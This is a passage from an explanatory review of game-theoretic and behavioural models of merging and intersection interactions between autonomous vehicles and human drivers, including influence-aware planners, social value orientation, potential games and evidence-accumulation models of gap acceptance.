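| Driver crosses an intersection first | backed up slightly | went first significantly more often (p < 0.0001) |

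Backing up emerged as a signal without anyone programming it, because the model predicted that a person would set off sooner if the AV moved away. The drivers moved in the intended direction, but their slowdown did not match that of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

The experiment is good evidence that an AV can influence how people drive, but weaker evidence that it should, because the two conditions differed in the AV's goal, and in the first scenario the added goal was simply to slow the other driver down. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a journal version, also reports that an AV with this planner was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. Efficiency here refers to the AV's progress, and the human driver may not have found the interaction more efficient.

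### Moves that test the other driver

The first planner models every human driver with the reward function learned from one person's demonstrations. In a second paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) let the AV learn whether the driver it has met is attentive or distracted. The distracted type has the same reward function, but with less weight on avoiding collisions.

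The AV assigns a probability to each driver type, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The new probability is proportional to the old one times the chance that a driver of that type would have acted as this driver just did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AV starts at 50% each for "attentive" and "distracted" and nudges towards the next lane. An attentive driver brakes with probability 0.8 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the driver brakes, the AV's belief in "attentive" rises to 80%. If the AV had stayed in the middle of its lane, both types would have driven on in much the same way and its belief would have barely changed.

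To give the AV a reason to nudge, the researchers added a reward for reducing entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p ln p. Entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 belief and 0.50 for an 80–20 one, so the nudge in the example lowers it by 0.19 when the driver brakes. The AV weighs this gain against its ordinary reward, which includes a term for avoiding collisions.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part in the simulator study. They either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone, while the AV either probed them or only watched. It probed by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. Averaged over probing and watching, the AV's estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. Probing gave more accurate estimates than watching in both cases. When the driver was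 distracted, the AV held back, for instance by returning to its own lane after a nudge.

An estimate of 0.66 still leaves a lot of doubt about a driver the AV is about to cut in front of, although the average includes the less accurate method. Probing is also most dangerous with the drivers it is meant to detect, because it tests attention by creating a situation in which attention matters. Sadigh's dissertation reports that in the simulated experiments, the AV's basic reward function sometimes led it dangerously close to the other car or into collisions. The 2016 paper did not test whether people accept being probed, and it notes that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

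The behaviour that looked most cooperative came from a simulation in the dissertation. The AV slowed down and shifted away to make room for the driver beside it, to find out whether that driver intended to merge into its lane. The simulated driver then completed the merge sooner. The AV's yielding was cooperation in the simplest sense, but its reward included nothing for helping the other driver.

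### Level-k reasoning

Stackelberg models need a leader and a follower, while level-k models sort drivers by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 driver ignores what others will do, and a driver at any higher level k best-responds to a driver at level k−1. If a level-0 active driver in the merge table merges as planned and a level-0 passive driver keeps speed, the choices at higher levels follow from these two.

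| Level | Active driver | Passive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | merges | keeps speed |
| 1 | waits | yields |
| 2 | merges | keeps speed |
| 3 | waits | yields |

Drivers' choices alternate between bold and careful with each added level of reasoning. When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, they reach the equilibrium that the level-2 driver prefers. Two level-2 drivers end up in a conflict, and two level-1 drivers end up in a standoff, even though each driver reasoned correctly about the opponent they imagined.

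The results depend heavily on the level-0 behaviour, which the modeller has to choose. If a level-0 passive driver yields instead of keeping speed, active drivers merge and passive drivers yield at every level, so the disagreements disappear.

An AV can treat the other driver's level as another hidden type. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories* (2025) cites work by Li and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues that represents types of human driver by cognitive level, and work by Zhang and colleagues that estimates a driver's aggressiveness from observed behaviour during the encounter. Suppose an AV on the ramp starts with equal probabilities that the passive driver is level 1 or level 2. In the first second, a level-1 driver eases off the accelerator with probability 0.7 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.2. If the driver eases off, the probability of level 1 rises to 0.35/0.45, or 78%.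 As the previous section showed, merging is the better choice when the chance of yielding is above 5/7, about 71%, so the AV merges. If the driver does not ease off, the probability of level 1 falls to 27% and the AV waits.

The AV could not tell a level-1 driver from a level-3 driver in this way, but it does not need to here because they act alike. Level-k models are also easier to extend to many vehicles because each driver responds to a fixed prediction of the others. In a Stackelberg game, the first leader has to anticipate the second driver's response, which in turn anticipates the third's. Lin and Tian mention level-k reasoning as a way to approximate drivers' limited rationality at intersections without signals.

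### Drivers who see different games

A driver who reasons correctly can still choose badly by misjudging the other vehicle's payoffs. Suppose the passive driver thinks the AV on the ramp is very timid and would get −2, not 3, from merging into an opened gap. In the driver's view of the game, waiting is always best for the AV, so the driver keeps speed. An AV that assumes the driver knows its true payoffs may commit to the merge and expect the driver to make room, but one that accounts for the driver's mistake will wait.

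A hypergame is a model of this kind, in which each player acts on their own perception of the game. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to one HDV among several AVs that exchange messages. Each vehicle tries to stay close to a reference trajectory without steering, braking or accelerating too hard. Its driving style is the set of weights it puts on these aims. It must also satisfy constraints such as not colliding.

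The human driver knows their own weights but recognises only the general style of each AV, so they replace its true weights with typical ones for that style. The largest error in this substitution is the cognitive threshold, ε_c. Drivers also ignore improvements too small to notice, and the largest improvement they ignore is the perceptual threshold, ε_p. The AVs solve the simplified game that the driver sees to predict the driver's trajectory, then plan their own around it.

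The paper's main theorem shows that if the AVs have correctly learned the driver's weights, the resulting plans form a "hyper Nash equilibrium" with a perceptual threshold of L·ε_c, where L is a positive constant. The driver loses at most L·ε_c by misjudging the AVs, and a driver who doesn't notice a loss of that size has no reason to change plans. In the proof, L grows with the square root of the number of AVs. Without a value for L, however, the theorem doesn't show whether real drivers would notice the loss.

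Chen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. One HDV drove in the left lane of a two-lane highway with three AVs on its right, one of which moved left. In the first experiments, all four vehicles started at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The AVs learned the driver's weights from a noisy recording of the whole encounter, then planned the encounter again from the start. With the method, all vehicles reached their destinations without breaking a constraint in every run. In 1,000 comparison runs, the AVs used inaccurate weights for the driver and did not model the driver's perceived game. The success rate in these runs was low even when the weights were nearly right, which suggests that much of the benefit came from modelling the driver's misperception.

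That result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the AVs had already seen the encounter they were about to plan. A second, more realistic experiment divided a six-second lane change into five stages and let the AVs learn as they went. It was repeated 50 times. The AVs learned nothing useful in the first 1.2 seconds, when the HDV had no reason to react to anyone. Once the vehicles began to interact, the relative error in the estimated weights fell and stayed below 0.04. However, the simulated driver followed the same model that the AVs used to interpret its behaviour. The AVs also knew the driver's intended final position, which is often the main thing they need to find out on a real road.

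### When the person does not follow

The hypergame model does not need the human to act as a follower, but the planner by Sadigh and colleagues does. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the driver would not work in adversarial situations. In the merge table, an active vehicle that acts as leader merges, and a passive vehicle that acts as leader keeps its speed. Each move is meant to force the other vehicle to give way, but if both vehicles try to lead, neither gives way and both get a payoff of −10.

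Let q be the probability that the passive driver accepts the follower's role. Merging then gives the active vehicle an average payoff of 3q − 10(1 − q) = 13q − 10. Waiting gives 0, because the passive driver will keep speed beside a waiting vehicle whether or not they accept that role. Merging is therefore better than waiting only if q is above 10/13, about 77%. If the payoff for a conflict is −100 instead of −10, the threshold rises to about 97%. Planning an AV's actions as if every driver will follow amounts to setting q to 100%.

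Belief updating replaces that assumption with an estimate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) built a controller for forced merges in dense traffic that estimates other drivers' intentions from their trajectories, predicts what they will do next and plans the AV's path accordingly. Observing those trajectories takes time that a merging vehicle may not have. On the ramp in the first section, each second of observation used up 20 of the remaining 100 metres.

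Another reply is to let the AV try to lead but require it to back out before a collision. Suppose that the AV loses 2 by backing out and that the passive driver, who loses hardly any time, gets 1. A passive driver who knows the AV will back out gets 1 from keeping speed and −1 from yielding, so has no reason to yield. The safety rule prevents the crash, but it also removes the commitment that made the AV a leader. It does reduce the AV's loss from a failed attempt. If some drivers yield anyway, perhaps because they don't know that the AV will back out, trying to lead is worthwhile for the AV when more than 40% of drivers yield. That share would presumably become harder to reach as people got used to AVs.

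The model also assumes that the person knows the AV's plan. An AV that intends to drive straight for a second and then cut in looks, for that second, like a car staying in its lane. Sadigh's dissertation first describes a person who extrapolates the plan from the AV's movements so far, then assumes for simplicity that the extrapolation is correct, on the grounds that the planning horizon is short. But Sadigh also says that the planner would need a longer horizon on real roads. The further ahead an AV plans, the less of its plan other people can guess.

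People also don't optimise as neatly as the model's driver, even setting aside reaction times and misjudged speeds. Frequent replanning limits the resulting errors, because each new plan starts from what the person actually did. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles together with a simulated robot. The robot wrongly treated them as perfect collaborators, but teams finished significantly faster when it replanned after each of the person's moves than when it kept to its original plan. During a merge, however, an AV may not have time to recover from a bad prediction as the robot could in the puzzles. Replanning also makes it harder for a driver to know the AV's plan, since the AV may be about to change it.

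Sadigh considers the planner's restriction to one human driver an even bigger limitation. If an AV merges in front of someone to make them slow down, the drivers behind may also have to brake, which can start the congestion that Yoo and Langari describe. The AV's reward function leaves out these delays unless its designers give some weight to other drivers' interests. Di and Shi noted in 2020 that the effect of such AVs on traffic as a whole was unknown.

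## Giving weight to other drivers' interests

A model can give weight to other drivers' interests by adding their gains and losses to the deciding driver's payoff. MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"), a lane-change rule that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, sets this weight with a single number.

### A politeness factor

MOBIL uses acceleration as its payoff. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may be able to accelerate in the next lane, and the difference between the two accelerations is that driver's gain from changing lanes. The rule also counts two other drivers: the new follower, who would be directly behind after the lane change, and the old follower, who is directly behind before it. The new follower drives the passive vehicle. The active driver changes lanes if

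own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold,

where p is the politeness factor. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, explain that the threshold prevents lane changes for a marginal advantage.

Suppose a lane change would raise the active driver's acceleration by 0.6 m/s², lower the new follower's by 0.9 and raise the old follower's by 0.1, and that the threshold is 0.1. The two followers together lose 0.8. At p = 0.5 the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is above the threshold, so the car changes lanes. At p = 1 the score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it stays in its lane. The decision changes at p = 0.625, where the score equals the threshold.

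A selfish driver has p = 0, and Treiber and Kesting note that most other lane-changing models in effect assume this. At p = 1, a driver gives the followers' accelerations the same weight as their own. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) reports realistic lane changes at values around 0.2. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) also allows negative values, which it describes as aggressiveness and which mean that a driver counts other people's losses as gains.

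Politeness can also make a driver move over for a faster car behind. Suppose changing lanes would reduce the slower driver's acceleration by 0.1 m/s², increase the faster driver's by 1.0 m/s² and affect nobody in the other lane. At p = 0 the slower driver stays in lane, but at p = 0.5 the score is 0.4 and the driver moves over. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes this as a "pushy" driver inducing the car ahead to change lanes.

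Only the active driver makes a decision in MOBIL. A car-following model sets the passive vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the car in front and how fast it is closing that distance, so the passive vehicle cannot choose to open a gap in advance or refuse to open one. A separate safety criterion rules out any lane change that would make the passive vehicle brake harder than a set limit, about 4 m/s² in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. That work applies the politeness condition only to discretionary lane changes. A driver whose ramp is about to end therefore has to meet only the safety criterion, and smaller losses to the followers do not affect the decision.

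The safety criterion is only as realistic as the car-following model it uses. In the ramp example from the first section, the passive driver only needed to brake gently, at 1.25 m/s². *Agents for Traffic Simulation* uses the Intelligent Driver Model. With the paper's settings for a normal driver, this model gives braking of almost 20 m/s² in the same situation, about twice what a car can manage, so MOBIL would forbid the merge. Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that the Intelligent Driver Model overreacts to the very small gaps that cut-ins leave.

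### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. It is usually an angle φ, and a driver with that angle maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, name four points on this scale.

| Angle | What the driver maximises | Type |
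|---|---|---|
| −45° | 0.71 × (own reward − other's reward) | competitive |
| 0° | own reward | egoistic |
| 45° | 0.71 × (own reward + other's reward) | prosocial |
| 90° | other's reward | altruistic |

Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic (egoistic). For φ below 90°, dividing the formula by cos φ gives own reward + tan φ × other's reward, so tan φ weights the other driver's interests as p does in MOBIL. Equal weight corresponds to φ = 45° or p = 1, and p = 0.2 corresponds to a φ of about 11°.

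The merge table from the second section shows how the angle affects the passive driver's choice. If the active driver merges and the passive driver yields, they get 3 and −1 respectively. If the active driver waits and the passive driver keeps speed, they get 0 and 2. A passive driver who moves first chooses between these outcomes, which are worth 3 sin φ − cos φ and 2 cos φ to them. The two values are equal at 45°, so this driver yields only if they care more about the other driver than about themselves. That threshold is high, but the active driver loses little by waiting here. If the ramp is about to end and waiting leaves the active driver with −3, the passive driver yields at any angle above about 27°.

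When both drivers choose at the same time, a higher angle does not determine who goes first. At every angle from 0° to 90°, the passive driver prefers to yield if the other driver merges and to keep speed if the other driver waits, because slowing down beside a car that isn't going to merge helps nobody. If the active driver is selfish, both equilibria in the table remain, whatever the passive driver's angle in this range.

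### Inferring the angle from motion

Drivers' angles can't be observed directly, so Schwarting and colleagues estimate them from how the cars move. They first learn the drivers' reward functions from recorded traffic by inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Sadigh and colleagues used on simulator driving. For each candidate angle, the model then computes the trajectory that a driver with that angle would choose. The closer this trajectory is to the driver's actual path, the more likely the angle. The AV updates the estimate during the encounter and uses it to predict the next few seconds and plan its own path. Schwarting and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium rather than a leader-follower solution because it is often unclear in traffic who leads.

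The predictions were tested on 92 merges into congested traffic from the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. The baseline model treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction model | Squared position error (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no interaction | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with continually re-estimated angles | 0.753 |

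The full method cuts the squared error by 25%, compared with only 5% for the game without the angle. The typical error in metres therefore falls by about 13%. This is good evidence that drivers differ in a way worth tracking, but weaker evidence that they differ in altruism, since any measure of each driver's recent behaviour would probably improve short-term predictions.

In one of the recorded merges, both drivers looked egoistic after two seconds, and the gap was too small. At five seconds the passive driver dropped back, and the estimated angle became more prosocial. After the other car merged, the passive driver closed the gap and looked egoistic again. In a separate simulated merge, the passive driver had a true angle of 80°. The estimate was poor while the cars were far apart, converged quickly on the true value as the AV neared the end of its lane, and drifted away after the merge.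 An AV can therefore learn little about a driver's angle until their paths conflict.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (p < 0.002). They suggest that an AV might become more competitive when it merges.

### Training AVs on other drivers' outcomes

Schwarting and colleagues calculate an AV's best plan from a model of the other drivers. In reinforcement learning, a simulated AV instead tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. If the reward includes other drivers' outcomes, the AV can learn how to help them. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) trains a group of AVs this way on a motorway that another vehicle is trying to join. The AVs share what they observe but not what they plan to do. *RACE-SM* (2024) uses SVO in the reward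 for an AV that merges from an on-ramp.

Toghi and colleagues use "cooperation" only for an AV's altruism towards other AVs and call its altruism towards human drivers "sympathy". They separate the two because AVs with the same programming can count on each other, whereas a human driver may not return a favour. The SVO angle φ sets how much an AV cares about others, and a second angle θ divides that concern:

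reward = cos φ × own + sin φ × (sin θ × other AVs' + cos θ × human drivers').

When both angles are 45°, an AV gives its own outcome a weight of 0.71 and the outcomes of each of the two groups a weight of 0.5. Nearby human drivers get more weight than distant ones, and a successful merge earns a bonus.

Toghi and colleagues compared selfish AVs, AVs that gave weight only to other AVs' interests, and AVs that also gave weight to human drivers' interests. They trained the AVs for 15,000 simulated episodes and tested them on 2,000 new ones. Altruistic AVs produced more successful merges, better traffic flow and fewer safety problems than selfish ones. The best weighting lay between complete selfishness and selflessness, and some AVs gave up part of their own reward to improve the overall result.

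Toghi and colleagues excluded episodes in which the merging vehicle could get in without help or the AVs had no chance to help. They also arranged the traffic so that no AV could open the gap alone. The benefit would presumably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where most merges are easy.

The human drivers were also simulated, using the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, with a politeness factor of sin φ and angles drawn from a laboratory experiment on people's social preferences. This factor never exceeds 1, and even the most altruistic of these drivers counts their own gain in full. Toghi and colleagues question models of human driving that come from traffic without AVs, because people may drive differently around AVs. Their AVs make decisions without an explicit model of human drivers, but they learned entirely from drivers simulated with such models.

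### Potential games

An outcome chosen for the good of a group may still leave some of its drivers dissatisfied. A potential game avoids part of this problem because a single function, the potential, reflects every player's incentive to deviate. When one player changes action, the potential rises if that player gains and falls if that player loses. In an exact potential game, it changes by the same amount as the player's payoff. The combination of actions with the highest potential is a Nash equilibrium, because any player who could gain by switching would raise the potential further. A computer can therefore find an equilibrium by maximising the potential.

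That equilibrium may still be bad for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a driver who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 whatever the other does. The potential is therefore 0 if both cooperate, 1 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Maximising it leads both drivers to defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic*, build a potential game for connected AVs and HDVs at intersections without signals. Each vehicle's reward includes an individual term for progress and comfort, and a term shared with each vehicle whose path it crosses. The shared term is the difference between their arrival times at the crossing point. A car 40 metres away at 10 m/s arrives in 4 seconds, and one 45 metres away at 9 m/s arrives in 5, so the shared term is 1. If the second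 car slows to 7.5 m/s, it arrives in 6 seconds and the shared term rises to 2 for both cars.

The potential adds up each vehicle's own part of the reward and counts each shared part once. Fang and colleagues call this the system utility and argue that maximising it serves both the individual and the system. The sum of all the rewards would instead count each shared part twice, once for each vehicle. Maximising the potential is therefore best for the system only if one accepts this definition of system utility.

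Two sets of weights adapt the game to the vehicles present. The first measures how much each vehicle matters by its Shapley value, a player's average contribution over all the groups it could join. A car in the middle of the intersection has a high value, which falls to zero as it drives away. The second set, α and β, describes drivers' preferences. A driver with a high α cares more about their own progress, and one with a high β reacts more strongly to conflicts with others. The method adjusts α and β to reduce the difference between each human driver's predicted and actual behaviour.

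These adjustments weaken the guarantee of equilibrium. For each pair of vehicles, the adapted function uses the average of their β values. A driver who ignores conflicts may therefore gain by speeding up even though the function falls, which cannot happen in a true potential game.

The simulations ran 100 trials for each share of automated vehicles, with about eight vehicles in each trial. A trial succeeded if no vehicles crashed and all of them cleared the intersection within 40 seconds. The table also includes a rival method that assumes every vehicle will cooperate.

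| Share of AVs | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, full method | 93% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Success, weights never updated | 79% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Collisions, full method | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collisions, rival method | 9% | 11% | 18% | 10% | 9% | 0% |

With 37.5% AVs, updating only the drivers' preferences raised the success rate from 79% to 89%, and updating only the Shapley values raised it to 90%, so learning preferences was not the main source of the improvement. The collision rates are impressive compared with the rival method's, but a 1% rate means a collision in only one of the 100 trials, and no collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

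The simulated human drivers came from an earlier paper, *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Hang and colleagues, 2023), which fitted them to 79 interactions at one intersection in Shanghai and sorted them into aggressive, normal and conservative types, mainly by speed. *Towards Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic* (Fang, Hang and Sun) reports that the model reproduced the order in which real vehicles went through in 92% of cases. The simulated drivers trade progress against safety much as the planner assumes, which probably makes their preferences easier to learn than a real driver's.

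### The field test

The 2026 paper also reports tests with real vehicles at the Tongji Small Town test site. In the first run, two AVs used a startup's commercial driving software and an experienced driver drove a third car. All three accelerated towards the intersection for eight seconds, braked abruptly at about ten seconds and stopped. The human driver soon set off and left first. Neither AV moved until its safety driver took over, one at about 24 seconds and the other at about 35.

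For the second run, the researchers switched the AVs to the potential game and added three virtual HDVs, which the AVs treated as real traffic. They also gave the human driver a display of recommended speeds, which the driver was free to ignore. One virtual car kept accelerating when the method had predicted that it would slow down. The method reclassified the car as aggressive and made an AV brake until the car had passed. At two seconds, the human driver considered accelerating, but a second later saw several vehicles approaching fast and decided to follow the recommended speed. All the vehicles got through without a deadlock.

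Fang and colleagues conclude that their method prevents deadlocks and reduces the need for safety drivers to intervene. The runs show that it can control real cars, at ten decisions a second, in traffic that includes a human driver. They do not show how much better it is than the commercial software, because the traffic and the advice to the human driver also differed between the two runs. The advice may have mattered a great deal, since a driver who knows which speed would suit the AVs can agree to it, whereas the drivers in the first run had to guess. The method also assumes that every vehicle within 80 metres transmits its exact position and speed, which ordinary HDVs do not.

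### Motive or fitted number

Schwarting and colleagues infer altruism from motion. In Fang and colleagues' model, β measures how strongly a driver reacts to a conflict that also endangers that driver. They say that α and β approach each driver's true selfishness and altruism, but a driver who brakes to avoid being hit is protecting themselves, even if the other car benefits. Fang and colleagues also describe drivers with a high β as conservative.

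In the merge table, one act of yielding reveals little about how much weight a driver gives to the other's interests. Suppose both drivers choose at once and the passive driver estimates the chance that the other will merge. An egoistic passive driver yields if the estimate is above 25%, a prosocial one above about 15%, and an altruistic one above about 7%. At an estimate of 40%, all three yield. Their behaviour differs only when a merge seems unlikely, and those encounters offer the least interaction to learn from.

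An inattentive driver can also look considerate. A driver who slows while glancing at a phone opens the same gap as one who means to let somebody in, but may close it after looking up. Sadigh and colleagues' probing AV, described in the previous section, tried to distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones, but not considerate drivers from nervous ones.

One angle estimated in *SocialTraj* (2025) is hard to interpret as a motive. In a merge from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80, the passive vehicle stayed slow while the other car moved in, and its estimated angle rose to about 135°. *SocialTraj* interprets this as strong altruism, but at 135° the weight on the driver's own reward is −0.71. Taken literally, this means the driver was trying to make their own trip worse. It seems more likely that the driver was simply cautious, or in no hurry to close the gap in a traffic jam.

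The finding that merging drivers are more competitive has a similar alternative explanation. These drivers are running out of road, and if the learned reward function understates how much that matters to them, the model can fit their urgent driving only by assigning them a more competitive angle. The same driver might look prosocial a minute later, when someone else is trying to merge.

Some models separate what drivers want from how much they care about others. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) gives each driver one set of hidden weights for personal goals and another hidden value for cooperativeness. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) describes two motorway drivers who both dislike braking and steering. The egoistic one holds speed and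 ignores the merging car, while the prosocial one may slow down or change lanes. This separation describes behaviour more clearly, but recordings still show only what drivers did. As a merging driver nears the end of a ramp, they need more help and are also more likely to force their way in, so the driver in the main lane has both a kind and a selfish reason to yield. To separate these reasons, an experiment would have to vary one without the other, for instance by using a car that visibly needs room but won't cut in.

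A driver's motive for making room may not matter for predicting the next second or two. It matters more when an AV relies on its estimate of that driver in a new situation. A considerate driver may make room for an AV that waits, but a nervous one may do so only when the AV looks about to move.

### Who pays for courtesy

As the merge table showed, yielding lowers the payoff of the AV's own passenger. It may also lower the payoffs of the drivers behind, but the AV takes their losses into account only if its designers included them among the people whose payoffs it weighs. Suppose a passive AV in that table moves first and has an angle of 60°, so that it weights its own payoff by 0.5 and other people's by 0.87. If it counts only the merging driver, yielding is worth about 2.1 and keeping speed is worth 1, so it yields. If it also counts three followers who each lose 1 when it brakes, their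 losses cancel the merging driver's gain of 3. Yielding is then worth −0.5, and the AV keeps speed.

MOBIL counts only the two nearest followers, but a courteous AV's braking could also affect drivers further back by starting the kind of congestion described in the previous section. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* describes how each driver behind a lane change in dense traffic brakes slightly harder than the one ahead, until cars further back come to a standstill. Treiber and Kesting point out that the driver who causes such a breakdown is unaffected by it and probably unaware of it, because it takes several minutes to develop. An AV that learned only from what happened around it would not detect the breakdown either.

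AVs sometimes help one human driver by holding up another. Toghi and colleagues describe two AVs that line up to slow one HDV so that another can change lanes and reach its exit. This may be good for the group, but the driver who is held up never agreed to it and might reasonably think the two cars are blocking the road. In one of Fang and colleagues' simulations, the method detected that a human driver was not slowing down and gave that driver priority, while two AVs braked. This prevented the crash that occurred when the method did not update its estimates. However, it also favoured the driver who had yielded least, which human drivers could learn to exploit.

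Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an AV's user could set the angle that determines how generous it is, or that the angle could change with the traffic situation. A passenger who is late for work has a reason to set it low. If Toghi and colleagues are right that traffic does best when AVs give up a little, each passenger gains by choosing a selfish AV and relying on everyone else's to be generous.

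## How people time and negotiate a merge

The planners in the last two sections predict a human driver's trajectory by finding the one that would bring the driver the most reward. Behavioural models instead describe how people reach a decision, including how long they take and what mistakes they make. The simplest is gap acceptance, from the first section, which uses a driver's critical gap, the smallest gap that driver would take.

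### Free, cooperative and forced merges

In the ramp example from the first section, the gap lasted 1.8 seconds, so a driver with a critical gap of 1.5 seconds would take it but one with a critical gap of 2.0 seconds would not. Researchers can only infer a range for a driver's critical gap from the gaps the driver rejects and accepts. If a driver lets a 1.5-second gap go by and takes one of 1.9 seconds, the critical gap is between the two. But a driver may refuse a 1.9-second gap at the start of a ramp and take a 1.5-second gap near its end. No fixed value can account for that, so modellers let the critical gap depend on circumstances such as how much ramp remains.

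The passive driver can change the gap too. If that driver brakes at 1 m/s² for three seconds, the gap grows from 45 metres to 49.5. At the passive vehicle's new speed of 22 m/s, the gap lasts 2.25 seconds, so the more cautious driver now merges as well. An analyst who looked only at the moment of merging would see a driver accepting a comfortable gap and would miss that the passive driver had helped by braking.

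Hidas, who built simulations of merging traffic in the early 2000s, distinguished three kinds of lane change by how the gap between the lead and passive vehicles changes. In a free lane change, the gap stays nearly constant. In a cooperative one, it widens before the active vehicle enters, because the passive driver makes room. In a forced one, it widens only afterwards, because the passive driver has to brake. This definition of cooperation doesn't require guessing drivers' motives, but the gap can also widen early because the lead vehicle speeds up.

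*Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges* (Lee, 2006) uses a single critical gap function for all three kinds of merge, with variables that capture the differences between them. *Modeling Acceleration Decisions for Freeway Merges* (Choudhury, Ramanujam and Ben-Akiva, 2009) adds a stage in which the driver chooses a merging plan. It also models which gap the driver aims for, whether that gap is acceptable and how the driver accelerates. Choudhury's earlier thesis, *Modeling Driving Decisions with Latent Plans* (2007), calls such plans latent because video shows a car drawing level with a gap, but not whether its driver is hoping for courtesy or about to push in.

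Choudhury and colleagues estimated all parts of their model together from vehicle trajectories on Interstate 80 in California, then ran the model in a traffic simulator and compared the results with aggregate data from US Highway 101. Agreement with aggregate data is useful for predicting congestion, but it cannot confirm the plans the model assigns to individual drivers.

In these models, drivers compare the gap with the critical gap instantly. But a driver with five seconds of ramp left has far fewer options if deciding takes two seconds rather than half a second.

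### A running total of evidence

Evidence accumulation models treat a decision as a running total. What the driver sees keeps adding evidence for or against going, mixed with noise, and the driver decides when the total reaches a boundary. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. Nearly all use some form of the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for simple laboratory choices:

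dx = v dt + σ dW.

Here x is the total evidence so far, v (the drift) is the average rate at which evidence comes in, and σ dW is random noise. The boundaries a and −a stand for the two choices. The first boundary x reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there is the decision time. Moving the boundaries further apart makes decisions slower but more accurate.

In a typical laboratory task the drift stays constant, but a gap in traffic changes while the driver is looking at it. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, therefore tie the drift to the gap in front of an oncoming car:

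dx = α(TTA + βd − θ) dt + dW.

TTA, the car's time-to-arrival, is its distance d divided by its speed, so a faster car at the same distance counts as a smaller gap. The parameter β sets how much each metre matters compared with each second. The parameter θ works like a critical gap. Evidence favours going while TTA + βd is above θ and staying once it is below θ. The parameter α is the strength of the evidence relative to the noise.

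This example uses invented values of α = 1, β = 0.02 and θ = 7, with an oncoming car 120 metres away travelling at 20 m/s. The car's time-to-arrival is 6 seconds, so TTA + βd is 8.4, or 1.4 above θ. This surplus shrinks by 1.4 every second as the car approaches. Without noise, the accumulated surplus after t seconds is 1.4t − 0.7t². A driver with boundaries at ±0.5 goes after about half a second. A more cautious driver with boundaries at ±0.8 never goes, because the total peaks at 0.7 after one second. This driver decides to stay when the total reaches −0.8, at about 2.5 seconds. Both drivers judge the gap identically, so the difference in their decisions comes only from their boundaries. Noise would make each driver's response vary from one occasion to the next, and measured response times would also include the time needed to see the car and move a foot.

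### Left turns, and a merge on video

Zgonnikov and colleagues tested the model on sixteen people in a driving simulator. The participants stopped at junctions in a virtual town and turned left either before or after an oncoming car. The car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, with a time-to-arrival of 4, 5 or 6 seconds. They went first in 47% of 1,878 turns, and more often when the car was further away in distance or time. But they took longer to set off when the time-to-arrival was longer.

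This is the opposite of what fixed boundaries imply. A larger gap supplies evidence for going faster, so the total should reach the boundary sooner. The researchers' explanation is urgency: a driver with little time left settles for less evidence. In their model the boundaries shrink as the car approaches,

b = ±b₀ / (1 + e^(−k(TTA − τ))),

where b₀ is the full height, τ is the time-to-arrival at which the boundary has fallen to half of it, and k sets how abruptly it falls. With k = 1 and τ = 4 seconds, the boundary stands at 88% of its full height when the car is 6 seconds away and at 12% when it is 2 seconds away.

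Two simpler versions with fixed boundaries matched the participants' choices as well as the full model did, but failed to match their timing. A test of choices alone, such as the one in which Kang and Rakha's repeated game scored 86%, could not have distinguished the three models. The full model also predicted conditions that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Its predicted response times were least accurate when the oncoming car was travelling at 135 km/h, which is unusually fast for a town. The experiment recorded no response times for decisions to stay, so it could not test the model's timing for those decisions.

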